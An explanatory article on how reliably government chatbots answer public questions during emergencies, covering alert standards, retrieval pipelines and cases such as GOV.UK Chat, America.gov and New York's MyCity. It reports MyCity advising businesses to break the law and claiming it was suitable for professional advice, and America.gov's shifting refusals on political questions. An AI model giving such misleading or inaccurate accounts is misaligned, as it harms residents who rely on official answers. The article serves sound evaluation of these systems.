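# Reliability of government chatbots answering public questions during emergencies

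## What an emergency changes for a government chatbot

A government chatbot is a conversational system that a public body provides to answer people's questions about its services or current conditions. A resident types or speaks a question and gets a reply in ordinary language instead of a list of links. Cities, states and national governments run these systems mostly for everyday matters like taxes, permits, benefits and trash collection. But during a wildfire, flood, storm or disease outbreak, some people will ask the same chatbot whether they are in danger and what to do.

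### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of chatbot follows a script. Its designers write a tree of questions and fixed replies, and the user moves through it by picking options or typing words that the software matches against a list. Atlanta runs one for 311, the non-emergency service through which US residents report problems such as potholes. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people about it and 144 survey comments. Users had to guess which keywords the software would recognise, and one had to report a sidewalk problem as a street problem before the system would open a case. In an emergency, a script lets staff approve every sentence before anyone reads it, but they also have to write every sentence themselves.

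Newer systems use a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes answers word by word. An LLM on its own answers from its training text, so public bodies add a search step. The system first finds relevant official text, and the LLM then writes its answer from that text. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These chatbots handle loosely worded questions far better than a script does, but their answers are only as current as the official pages they search.

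Some systems can also query live data. Maricopa County in Arizona launched one, Mari, in June 2026. *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (Quinlan, 2026) describes a RAG component for text and a set of mapping tools. When a resident asks for the nearest facility, the tools locate the address on a map, measure the distance to every record in a dataset and return the closest. Mari can also list the dogs that are up for adoption. However, a system with live data on some subjects may have none on hazards. Quinlan gives "Is my property in a flood zone?" as an example of a question for such tools, but the answer comes from a map of long-term risk that does not change during a flood.

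Four government chatbots that answer from official pages differ in scope and maturity. New York City opened MyCity in 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Ask CAL FIRE, on the website of California's state fire agency since May 2025, offers "near-real-time emergency information" in 70 languages (Governor of California, *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages*, 2025). GOV.UK Chat is part of the British government's app, and the Government Digital Service still describes it as experimental (*Download the GOV.UK app*, 2025). The US federal government launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources and, according to Oberoi (*The US government now has an AI chatbot*, 2026), will only give information until forms and renewals are added from 2027.

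### Who holds which part of the answer

One agency can usually answer a question about a parking permit, but in an emergency several agencies each have part of the answer. Weather services, such as the National Weather Service in the United States, warn of storms, floods and extreme heat. Local authorities usually order evacuations, often through a county sheriff or emergency manager. Fire agencies report where a fire is burning and what share of its edge is contained, meaning enclosed by a line that crews expect to hold. Relief agencies, such as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, handle aid afterwards. In an outbreak, public health agencies publish case counts and guidance. These responsibilities are divided differently between countries and sometimes between counties.

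A single question from a resident, such as whether it is safe to go home, can require answers from several agencies, and one agency's answer cannot replace another's. For example, a fire can be 80% contained while the evacuation order for a particular street still stands. A chatbot that relies only on the fire agency's page can then mislead residents even though the page is accurate.

Official text is not always reliable either. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an incorrect chatbot-generated graphic of where high winds might strike the coast, the emergency management expert Laura Myers told Bittle for *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (2026). Forecasting those winds was the weather service's job. If a graphic like that reaches the pages that a government chatbot searches, the chatbot can repeat the error with the county's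 authority behind it. Bittle also reports that emergency managers tend to write alerts in jargon and leave information out.

### How an official alert is built

An official alert is a time-stamped warning that an authorised body, such as a national weather service, issues for a stated area and period. Software can use it reliably only if it exists as structured data as well as prose. A widely used format for that data is the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), which grew out of a working group of more than 130 emergency managers and technologists that convened in 2001. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), the work of a technical standards body, defines the fields. The ones that matter most to a chatbot are these:

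| Field | What it records | Values or rules |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Whether the message is real | Actual, Exercise, System, Test, Draft |
| Message type | Its relation to earlier messages | Alert, Update (replaces earlier ones), Cancel (withdraws them); two more for acknowledgements and errors |
| Area | Where it applies | A description in words, plus an optional polygon, circle or geographic code |
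| Severity | The threat to life or property | Extreme, Severe, Moderate, Minor, Unknown |
| Urgency | How soon to act | Immediate, Expected (within the next hour), Future, Past, Unknown |
| Certainty | How sure the issuer is | Observed, Likely (above about 50%), Possible, Unlikely, Unknown |
| Effective, onset, expires | When the information applies, when the hazard should begin, when the message lapses | All three optional |
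| Response type | What people should do | Shelter, Evacuate, Prepare, Avoid, Monitor, AllClear and others |
| Language | The language of the text | US English if the issuer leaves it blank |

A program can use these fields to check whether an alert is active for a person at place *p* and time *t*. The alert's status must be Actual, *p* must be inside the area, *t* must be between the effective and expiry times, and no later Update or Cancel message may refer to the alert. The program can make all four checks instantly if it has the alert record and the person's location.

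The optional fields can make an alert harder to interpret. If the issuer gives no effective time, the alert takes effect when it is sent. If the issuer gives no expiry time, OASIS lets each recipient decide when the alert lapses, so two services can differ on whether the same alert is still active. If an alert has no polygon, the software has to interpret a phrase like "the northern part of the county". And because onset is separate from effective time, a flood warning can be active for hours before any flooding, so the correct answer can be yes to "is there a warning?" and no to "is there flooding?"

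### What differs from ordinary use

During a wildfire, the fire's edge and the list of closed roads can change within hours, unlike routine information such as the passport fee. A chatbot's answer can therefore go out of date before the user acts on it.

Location matters just as much. In one of OASIS's examples, an industrial fire may cause a major explosion. The commander at the scene orders everyone within half a mile to evacuate, and tells people in a zone stretching several miles downwind to shelter where they are. Households in the two zones can ask the same question but need opposite instructions, and a chatbot cannot give the right one without the address. A general answer works much better for most questions about benefits or permits.

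Questions also arrive in a surge. Malawi's health ministry ran a WhatsApp chatbot during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Ndemera, Hsieh and colleagues analysed three years of its records in *Describing a National Chatbot Deployed by the Ministry of Health in Malawi* (2026). Use peaked on 19 July 2020 at 9,493 accesses (each an entry into one of the chatbot's functions), about eighteen times the average for the days the chatbot was running. The content of questions shifts too. Mari's users in Maricopa County have asked mostly about routine matters. Quinlan reports that 14% of questions were about property taxes and tax payments, almost 8% about pet adoption and 3% about county jobs. Those questions are a poor guide to what the same residents would ask during a flood.

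People in danger write hurriedly. They misspell street names, leave out the town, and put two questions in one line. Many write in a different language from the authority's original warning, so translation can also distort the meaning. The keyword guessing that annoyed Atlanta's residents over refuse collection would be a much more serious fault in an emergency.

The last difference is that errors can do more harm. A wrong answer about a permit usually means lost money or a second trip, while an ordinary-looking reply to a health question can be lethal. *Chatbots in the fight against the COVID-19 pandemic*, a paper from May 2020, cites an earlier study in which 29% of chatbot responses to health questions could have caused harm, and 16% could have led to death, if the user had acted on them. The systems in that study predate LLM chatbots, so these percentages don't indicate how often current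 ones err.

### Four types of emergency question

It helps to sort emergency questions by how long an answer stays true and by who has the authority to give it.

Standing preparedness advice covers questions such as "How much brush should I clear around my house?" The answer stays correct for months or years, so an agency has time to review it, and either a script or a RAG system can deliver it.

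Questions about current conditions, such as "Is the river road flooded?", have answers that stay correct for only hours or minutes. To answer them, a chatbot needs live data or pages that staff update as fast as conditions change. Ask CAL FIRE uses one text box to offer both current information on wildfires of over 10 acres and general advice on protecting a home.

A request for personal instructions, such as "Must I leave?", is different because the answer depends on the person's exact location, the orders in force at that moment, and perhaps whether they have a car or rely on powered medical equipment. Local officials usually have the authority to order an evacuation, and a wrong answer can lead to deaths.

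Questions about aid after a disaster, such as "How do I get help with a damaged roof?", look most like a government chatbot's everyday work. The rules are steadier, although deadlines and the list of eligible areas can change for weeks afterward.

These kinds of questions can overlap. A person who types "is the fire near me" is asking about current conditions and very likely also wants to know whether to leave.

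### Scripted chatbots during COVID-19

Governments tried chatbots at scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2020, calls overwhelmed helplines, official guidance kept changing and sometimes reversed, and health authorities wanted a channel they could open quickly. *User Experience of COVID-19 Chatbots* (White, Martin and White, 2022), a review of ten papers, reports that some teams built and released a chatbot within five days.

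The fullest count comes from *Chatbot use cases in the Covid-19 public health response* (Amiri and Karahanna, 2022), a peer-reviewed study that identified 61 chatbots in 30 countries, including Clara on the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Forty-two gave out information and 34 assessed a user's risk from symptoms and exposure, with many doing both. Most of the 48 whose style of dialogue the reviewers could classify were scripted; 35 offered fixed choices, 9 mixed fixed choices with free text, and 4 relied on free-form questions.

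*General Characteristics and Design Taxonomy of Chatbots for COVID-19* (Lim, Custodio and colleagues, 2024) appears to contradict this, classing 26 of 56 chatbots as artificially intelligent and only 14 as rule-based. But its sample includes concepts and prototypes (developers had released only 26 of the 56), whereas Amiri and Karahanna excluded chatbots that existed only as proposals. The papers it reviews also date from before May 2022, when an "artificially intelligent" chatbot typically classified a typed question and picked a reply rather than composing one. Lim and colleagues found no additional human support in 79% of the chatbots.

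Keeping content current was hard even for scripted chatbots, and Amiri and Karahanna call it a "critical challenge". White and colleagues describe a Thai government chatbot whose team had to update its information daily and rewrite complex guidance into short pieces. The team used the questions the chatbot had failed to answer to decide what to write next. Many of the risk-assessment chatbots took their criteria from official health agencies, yet Amiri and Karahanna found that the questions these chatbots asked users varied significantly.

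It is largely unknown whether any of this improved people's health. *Chatbots and COVID-19* (Arnold, Purnat and colleagues, 2024), an editorial written mainly by World Health Organization staff, found that users' views were generally positive but that there was a clear lack of robust evidence on health outcomes. It also warned that some chatbots might do more harm than good.

Malawi's records are more useful than most because they cover the whole emergency, including failures. The chatbot was a script with fixed choices in English and Chichewa. Of its 347,117 accesses, 70.8% were for COVID-19 statistics, which describe current conditions, and 7.3% were for general information about the disease. The chatbot was out of service on 38% of days. The longest outage ran from February to December 2021, during the national vaccine rollout. For about four months of that outage, the emergency call centre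 was also shut because of unpaid bills.

A separate national health hotline took 2,196 calls from people reporting symptoms such as fever and cough. Ndemera and colleagues compare this with only two symptom reports through the chatbot, although its users also registered themselves as suspected cases 3,981 times. People may have preferred to describe an illness to a person. But the comparison is loose, because the hotline had been running since 2009, and in early 2020 Malawi had about 8.6 million mobile connections but only about 510,000 social media users.

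## How official pages become an answer

Malawi's chatbot sent people sentences that staff had written beforehand, but a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system composes a new answer every time, so mistakes can enter at several points between the official page and the reader. The British government's GOV.UK Chat is a good example because its developers have described its parts and published test results. It began as a prototype in July 2023 and now runs on LLMs from the US company Anthropic, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

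Suppose someone in Tewkesbury, an English town with a long history of floods, types "river coming up behind our house do we need to leave". The Government Digital Service has published no results for questions like this, but enough of the chatbot's design is public to trace where the answer could go wrong.

### Preparing the pages

GOV.UK Chat draws only on guidance from GOV.UK, the government's main website, which has about 80,000 pages of guidance according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Before anyone asks a question, software filters the site's content by its metadata (labels such as the type of document) to favour authoritative and current pages, and removes any that contain personal information. The chatbot may repeat outdated advice if the filter lets an old page through, and it cannot use a page that the filter wrongly removes.

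The software then splits each page into sections, usually called chunks, and keeps the headings above each one. A heading can limit who the advice applies to. For example, a page might say "You can stay where you are" under the heading "If you live above the second floor". Without the heading, the sentence would seem to apply to everyone, including people on the ground floor.

The pages GOV.UK Chat searches probably don't include the most important fact for the household in Tewkesbury, which is whether to leave. GOV.UK has national guidance on what to do in a flood, but the police or the local council would usually tell people to leave a particular street. GOV.UK Chat does not search their websites.

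### Finding the right passage

GOV.UK Chat searches by meaning instead of matching words. A program called an embedding model (Amazon's Titan, in this case) turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same to the question, and the search returns the chunks whose vectors are closest. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

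sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the chunk's. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated.

Searching by meaning helps people who write in a hurry. The Tewkesbury question doesn't contain the word "flood", but "river coming up" is close in meaning, so the search should still find the flood guidance. The Government Digital Service reports that the method handles varied phrasing well, apart from some edge cases.

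The search can confuse passages that are similar in meaning but have opposite consequences. "A flood warning is in force for this area" and "A flood warning is no longer in force for this area" share a subject and nearly all their words, so an embedding model may represent them almost identically. The search can also return a passage about the right hazard but the wrong place.

A second sort, known as re-ranking, then adjusts the order. The Government Digital Service reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave the types different weights, so that current and suitable pages rise above pages that only resemble the question. It has not published the weights, but a made-up example illustrates the idea. Suppose a technical guide for flood engineers has a similarity of 0.82 to the question and a household guide has 0.74. If technical guides have a weight of 0.8 and household guides a weight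 of 1, and the system multiplies similarity by weight, the scores become about 0.66 and 0.74, and the household guide correctly comes first. The same weights would do harm if an urgent instruction were in a technical notice, because they would lower its rank.

Only the passages near the top of the search results reach the LLM. If the search misses the right passage, even a well-written answer will leave out the information in it.

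### Sorting questions by intent

GOV.UK Chat also uses an LLM to identify the type of message it has received and choose a response strategy from a fixed set. It returns greetings and answers factual questions from GOV.UK content. When a user asks for advice, the service does not attempt to give it, but tries to offer another way forward. After the first pilot, the team added clarifying questions for ambiguous messages.

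"Do we need to leave" fits three of these categories. It is a factual question if there is an evacuation order, a request for advice if there is none, and ambiguous if the chatbot does not know where the house is. The person could get a summary of flood guidance, a polite refusal with a link, or a question in return. Because the LLM chooses among these itself instead of following a fixed decision path, slightly different wording might change the kind of reply. The Government Digital Service chose this approach for its balance of performance, cost, user experience and room to grow, which seems reasonable for questions about childcare or passports.

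GOV.UK Chat also uses a person's earlier messages as context for each new question. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official guidance page, tells users that clearing old chats will make answers on a new subject more accurate. Someone asking for help during a flood is unlikely to think of clearing last week's chat about selling their house.

### Writing and checking the answer

The LLM now receives the chosen chunks in a structured format, each with a description of its page and the headings above it. It also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, hidden from the user, to use only GOV.UK guidance and write in GOV.UK's style. The LLM must also cite the content it used. The Government Digital Service reports that these measures have reduced invented links and improved accuracy.

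When GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the LLM writes a partial answer. For Tewkesbury, the answer might include a link and sound advice on moving valuables upstairs and turning off the electricity, but not mention evacuation. A worried reader could take this to mean that nobody has told their street to leave. An LLM can also combine two correct passages into an incorrect sentence, or state a rule without its condition.

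The system has two sets of checks, which the team calls guardrails. The first blocks inappropriate questions before the LLM writes anything, and the second validates the finished answer. During the pilots, users tried 508 times to trick the system into giving an inappropriate or harmful reply, and never succeeded.

A filter may also block ordinary users in distress. Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains that the web version detected common forms of personal data, such as phone numbers, and stopped people from entering them. This protects privacy, but during a flood a person might include a phone number hoping for a call, and the filter could then stop the whole message. The service also tells people not to share personal information, although the right instruction may depend on their address.

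The check on the finished answer may catch a made-up telephone number or an offensive sentence, but it doesn't compare the answer with current local conditions, such as the river level. A faithful summary of national guidance would pass even if the police had ordered the user's street to evacuate ten minutes earlier.

Checking answers also takes time. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average in the pilots, and a clarifying question adds another exchange. The team is considering showing the start of an answer while the LLM writes the rest, which users liked in tests. But it would first have to redesign some of the guardrails, which can only check complete answers.

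### What the pilots measured

The Government Digital Service has run two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes their design, and its account of the earlier private beta explains how people reached the web version.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670, over four weeks |
| How people reached it | Links on selected business pages of GOV.UK | Apple's system for distributing trial versions of apps |
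| Answers that the team reviewed | 1,084 | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |

In the web pilot, the team also watched 99 people attempt five timed tasks each and asked 15 people to keep a diary for a week. For the app, it focused on what had changed, and 144 participants compared answers at four speeds. The participants were not a cross-section of the public, because they came through business pages or owned iPhones. The team does not report simulating an emergency.

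GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. The Government Digital Service credits its data scientists and better underlying models. It also says the chatbot beats widely used consumer assistants on questions about government.

Subject experts and automated tools, including an LLM that grades answers, rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. A true answer can therefore fail because it is incomplete, and the team says that failed answers often cover only part of the question. The remaining 10% thus includes incomplete answers as well as any false ones. Government Digital Service has not published how many are incomplete and how many are false, a difference that matters a great deal for safety.

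The team checks facts in the answers against GOV.UK, the same site the answers are drawn from. One of its six criteria, groundedness, is whether a response strictly follows the content that the search retrieved. These are sensible tests of whether the pipeline works, but they can't show whether the page was right when somebody asked, so an answer that repeats outdated flood advice could score full marks.

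The 90% figure is based on enough answers to be fairly precise. If it comes from the 1,338 questions in the app pilot, its margin of error is less than two percentage points either way. It is far less certain that the figure applies to questions about flooding, since it comes from questions about tax, benefits and visas. Reviewing more answers on those topics would not resolve that uncertainty.

The second headline figure is the answer rate, the share of in-scope questions that get an answer at all, which stands at 88%. The two figures need to be read together. LITRG, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which works on behalf of low-income taxpayers in Britain, notes in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) that government helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day by the government's own account. If GOV.UK Chat answered 100,000 questions a day at 90% accuracy, 10,000 answers would fall short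 of the standard. If it received 100,000 in-scope questions and answered 88% of them, the day would look like this:

- 79,200 people would get an accurate answer.
- 8,800 would get an answer that was incomplete or wrong.
- 12,000 would get no answer.

Even if only one in twenty of the faulty answers contained something false, that would be 440 false answers a day. Real use has been much lower, at about 300 questions a day, or a little over 15,000 in the seven weeks after the chatbot's quiet release on 26 March 2026. The government hopes for far more. Government Technology's *GOV.UK Chat now available on GOV.UK app* mentions research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions.

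In the app survey, 73% of respondents (about 33 people) found the tool useful and 64% (about 29) were satisfied. The survey had only 45 responses, and satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy because users often have no way of noticing that a confident answer is incomplete.

### Why a missing exception matters

LITRG ran its own test in May 2026 with common tax questions. The test was small, but it shows what an inaccurate answer looks like to the person who gets it.

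Some answers were good. When LITRG asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return, the chatbot correctly gave the limit for savings income as £10,000 and added that other circumstances might still require a return.

The chatbot got another question wrong. LITRG asked whether a person who gave a house to their sister would owe capital gains tax, the tax on an asset's rise in value, and the chatbot replied that they would not. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market price, so the giver can owe a lot of tax despite receiving no money.

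The third case is the most useful for thinking about emergencies. LITRG posed as someone with a pension of £33,000 who wanted to know whether they had to return their winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating costs. The chatbot began by answering no. But the government recovers the payment from people whose total taxable income exceeds £35,000, and LITRG had mentioned only the pension. Someone with another £3,000 of taxable income would be over the limit, so the correct answer was that it depends on their other income. The chatbot did go on to suggest checking the threshold and linked to the right page, but LITRG worries that people will read only the first line.

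Emergency instructions often have exceptions. Boiling tap water kills germs but does not remove chemicals, so "boil your water before drinking it" is dangerous advice when the water is contaminated with chemicals. An order to stay indoors may cover a whole town except for the streets nearest the fire. If a chatbot states the general rule first and the exception in its third sentence, a reviewer may judge the answer complete, but it may still mislead someone who is packing a car and reads only the first sentence. Tests of chatbots for emergency use would therefore have to score the first sentence separately.

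LITRG's results suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%, though it notes that its sample was much smaller than the government's and covered only tax. The two findings can both be correct, because accuracy on one topic can be lower than the average across all topics. Nobody has published an accuracy figure for floods or disease outbreaks.

### What the service offers in an emergency

Few people could use GOV.UK Chat in a flood today. Trendall reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) that the app had 563,000 registered users in May 2026, under 1% of the British population, and that they have to opt in to the chatbot. Anyone else needs a smartphone, the app and a government login, but not proof of identity.

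The chatbot does not appear to be available to the public on the GOV.UK website, where most people would look first. In March 2026 the team planned to start testing ways to put it there later that year. Government Digital Service's August account, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), mentions only app users and announces no web launch. A web version exists, but *Support GOV.UK Chat*, a manual for government developers, describes it as a tool for departments to test the chatbot.

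New users first see three messages, which explain what the chatbot is for, that AI can make mistakes and users should check the sources, and how the service uses their conversations. Neither these messages nor the guidance page mentions emergencies, and the published description of how the system sorts questions includes no category for a person in danger. Government Digital Service may have built a reply for such messages without describing it, but nothing published indicates that someone who reports a flood or a fire will see the number 999. The chatbot also cannot yet pass anyone to a human adviser.

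People also need time and a working connection to follow the advice to check the sources. Following a link takes a minute when the question is about childcare, but during an evacuation, the people who most need to verify an answer are the least able to do it.

### When the official source is missing or wrong

GOV.UK Chat's builders prefer a partial answer, or none, to a misleading one when official guidance is limited. This is a sound rule, but it can leave people no better informed in an emergency, because the official text they need often does not exist yet. A new hazard may have no page for hours, and a local order may exist only as a message from the police.

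A source can also be wrong, as the hurricane graphic in Alabama was, and restricting a chatbot to official text doesn't correct such errors.

America.gov, the US federal chatbot that opened on 29 September 2026, has made the question more pressing. It is advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources", and is also meant to become a main entrance to the federal government. *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that the president signed an order at the launch requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site.

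The first outside test of the America.gov chatbot's health answers came within a day. Céline Gounder, a physician and epidemiologist who reports for CBS News, asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) reports that it got some right and some wrong. One reporter's set of 37 questions can expose faults but isn't enough to estimate the chatbot's error rate on health questions in general.

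Gounder also points out that the health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country. A chatbot that answers from his department's pages gives patients little independent check on the department's advice.

A chatbot that draws on official pages can give a wrong answer because it misstates a correct page or because it repeats an incorrect one, and the two errors look the same to the user. Engineers can fix the first, but only the agency that owns the page can fix the second. Testers who only compare answers with their cited sources will miss errors in the sources themselves. During an outbreak, medical experts therefore need to check answers against the evidence as well as the official page.

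A chatbot that uses official sources can also correct officials. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, a report from the newsletter Popular Information (2026), compared several of President Trump's claims with replies from the America.gov chatbot. Trump had said the country required 72 injections for children. The chatbot replied that the country did not, that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gives guidance to clinicians, and that combination vaccines mean fewer injections than the number of diseases covered.

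### Who controls the answers

America.gov's replies on political subjects changed several times in two days. On the morning of 29 September, it told Popular Information that official figures showed no sharp fall in grocery prices since January 2025, which contradicted the president. By the afternoon it refused to answer the question, and by the evening it was answering similar questions again.

The chatbot also changed its answer about fraud in the 2020 presidential election. On the first day, it said that Joe Biden had won and that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. On 30 September, it declined to answer the question about fraud, saying it did not provide political commentary, according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times. It continued to contradict the president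 about inflation that day.

*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Axios, 2026) compared the chatbot's answers from different places that morning. Two reporters got refusals, while a colleague in Arkansas got the electoral vote count. By the time the article came out, the chatbot had returned to its original answers.

The evidence does not show that someone in the administration switched the answers off, though Popular Information blames the administration for the refusals. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer of the federal personnel agency, told Axios that there could be harmless reasons. A question about an election may be so close to what the system treats as too political that chance determines whether it gets an answer. The site also runs on two companies' models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, which may handle such questions differently, and it can reuse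 a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance might explain the refusals but said the guardrails could also be steering answers toward what the president or his party wants.

Nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is right. The federal General Services Administration did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the guardrails, and the chatbot declined to share its instructions. The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated".

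The operator of a RAG system can change its answers without editing any official page. It can rewrite the system prompt, remove sources from the search, change the re-ranking weights or widen the list of subjects that the chatbot refuses. Every answer would still come only from official sources. In an outbreak, a rule against political commentary could make the chatbot refuse a question about how many people have died, or whether a governor's advice matches the health agency's. A resident who got a refusal could not tell whether the figure was unavailable or the operator had decided not to give it.

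Staff can also use this power well. When a dam is about to fail, they may want the chatbot to answer every question about the valley with one approved sentence within minutes, and changing the system prompt is the fastest way to do that. The Government Digital Service has ruled out ad hoc fixes for particular questions, because GOV.UK Chat covers so many topics that every improvement has to work across all of them. That policy makes quiet interference with a single answer less likely, but it would also leave the team without an obvious way to correct a dangerous answer about Tewkesbury while the river was still rising.

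## Different answers to the same question

The changes in America.gov's answers may or may not have been deliberate, but most variation in a chatbot's answers occurs without anyone choosing it. Two neighbours who ask the same question at the same time can get different instructions and not know which to follow.

A chatbot is consistent if its answers mean the same thing, even in different words, when a person repeats or rewords a question. "Leave now" and "you need to go immediately" are consistent, but "leave now" and "I don't have information on that" are not. A consistent chatbot can still be wrong, for example by giving everyone the same outdated flood advice. But if two answers to one question contradict each other and the facts haven't changed in between, a tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right answer.

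### Where the variation comes from

At each step an LLM gives every possible next word a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and usually picks a word at random according to them. The standard formula is:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of word *i*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose someone asks whether a road is open, and at a temperature of 1 the first word has an 80% chance of being "No" and a 20% chance of being "Yes". At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "Yes" drops to about 6%. At 2, it rises to about 33%. Because each later word depends on the words before it, a reply that begins with "Yes" will tend to justify it, so one random choice can reverse the whole answer.

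With the temperature near zero, the software picks the most probable word every time, even when that word is wrong. This removes most of the randomness, but servers process many people's questions together, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change the choice between words that are almost equally probable.

Rewording a question can also change the answer, because the question's vector changes and the search may return different passages. The LLM can then write two answers, each faithful to a different page. A reviewer who compares each answer with its own source would pass both, even if the pages disagree.

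The wording of a question also affects which facts an LLM includes in its answer. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports how six widely used chatbots answered questions about voting. In Utah, mail ballots have a field for four digits of an identity number, but a ballot without them can still count because officials can check the signature instead. The signature check appeared in 10 of 12 answers to a direct question about this rule. When the researchers asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and 5 of those 9 left out the signature check. These chatbots tended to leave out the exception when asked broad questions, which are the kind people in a hurry are likely to ask ("what do I do about the flood").

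Many retrieval systems also have a cut-off, a minimum similarity that a passage must reach before the LLM may use it. If no passage reaches it, the chatbot says that it has no information. With a cut-off of 0.75, a question whose best match scores 0.76 gets a full answer, but the same question with one word changed might score 0.74 and get a refusal. To the user, the chatbot seems to have either full information on the subject or none, even though the two scores are almost the same. A lower cut-off would produce fewer refusals but let in more passages that have little to do with the question.

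Finally, the underlying data changes as agencies edit their pages and operators add sources or split the text into different chunks. In an emergency, people want answers to change when the facts do. But an update about one subject can also push a good passage about another out of the search results without anyone noticing, because nobody was editing the second subject.

These causes can also combine. In many systems, an LLM rewrites the question before the search or checks whether it is within the chatbot's scope. Random variation in the LLM's output at that stage can change which pages the system finds, or whether it searches at all, even when two people type the same words.

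### MyCity in New York

The best-documented case is a chatbot for business owners that New York City ran for a little over two years. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation launched it in September 2023 as part of MyCity, a portal meant to bring the city's services together. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

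On 29 March 2024, two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that New York City's chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. It said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. It also said that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal except in rare circumstances. A few days later, The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* reported that the chatbot's answers to the same question could change. It had told a tenant attorney that New Yorkers cannot withhold rent if a landlord doesn't make repairs. When reporters asked the question twice in the same words, both replies were drastically different from the one the attorney had received. One added that it came from an AI language model and "not a lawyer", a disclaimer the reporters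 had never seen in its answers before.

The reporters suspected that the city was changing the system while they tested it, which seems likely because the city had just rewritten the warnings on the chatbot's page. If so, the rent question can't show how much of the variation was random. The new warnings told people not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, but when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. A warning printed beside the chat box may not be in the system prompt or the text the chatbot retrieves.

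Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and said the city would find the problems and fix them. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an early online map service that gave bad directions at first and got much better.

In September 2024 New York City's chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, told the City Council that his office had moved the MyCity chatbot from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4 to improve its performance, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). A month later a council member, Erik Bottcher, asked how much the errors had fallen. *Council Member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024), also from citymeetings.nyc, records that Alex Foard, from the same office, described improvements but had no figures to offer. In March 2025 the office added content from the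 city's 311 service, which expanded the chatbot's scope from questions from business owners to almost any question about city government.

### The Comptroller's audit

The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, examined the whole portal, which had cost more than $100 million, and published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* on 30 December 2025. Only a small part of the report covers the chatbot, but that part is unusually specific.

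The auditors asked whether a restaurant could "dispose of my trash 5 ft away from my property line". The chatbot apologised, said it had no information and explained that it could only discuss New York City government topics. When the auditors asked again in the same words, it gave a detailed answer.

The wording was identical, so it can't have caused the difference. A fixed cut-off would also give the same result for the same question and the same pages. Either some step in the system involved chance, or the data changed between the two attempts. The city's officials favoured the first explanation, telling the auditors that the output of generative AI may not always be consistent. The auditors thought the office's continuing updates to the data might be responsible. They don't say how long they waited before asking again, so we can't tell from the audit which explanation is right.

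Small changes in wording also changed the answers. "Any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" got no useful answer, but the same words ending in "for 5 year old kid" got a detailed one. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" affected the replies. The auditors warned that this could particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language. During a flood, the same problem could affect anyone who has to type with one hand.

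According to the office's own records from July and August 2025, staff examined 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had not answered 23 of them (48%). Five of the 23 were about childcare, and one was about who the mayor was. The 48% is not a reliable estimate of the chatbot's overall failure rate, because the audit doesn't describe how staff chose the questions. Refusals like these could have been produced by a cut-off that was too strict or by an LLM that misjudged which questions were about city government.

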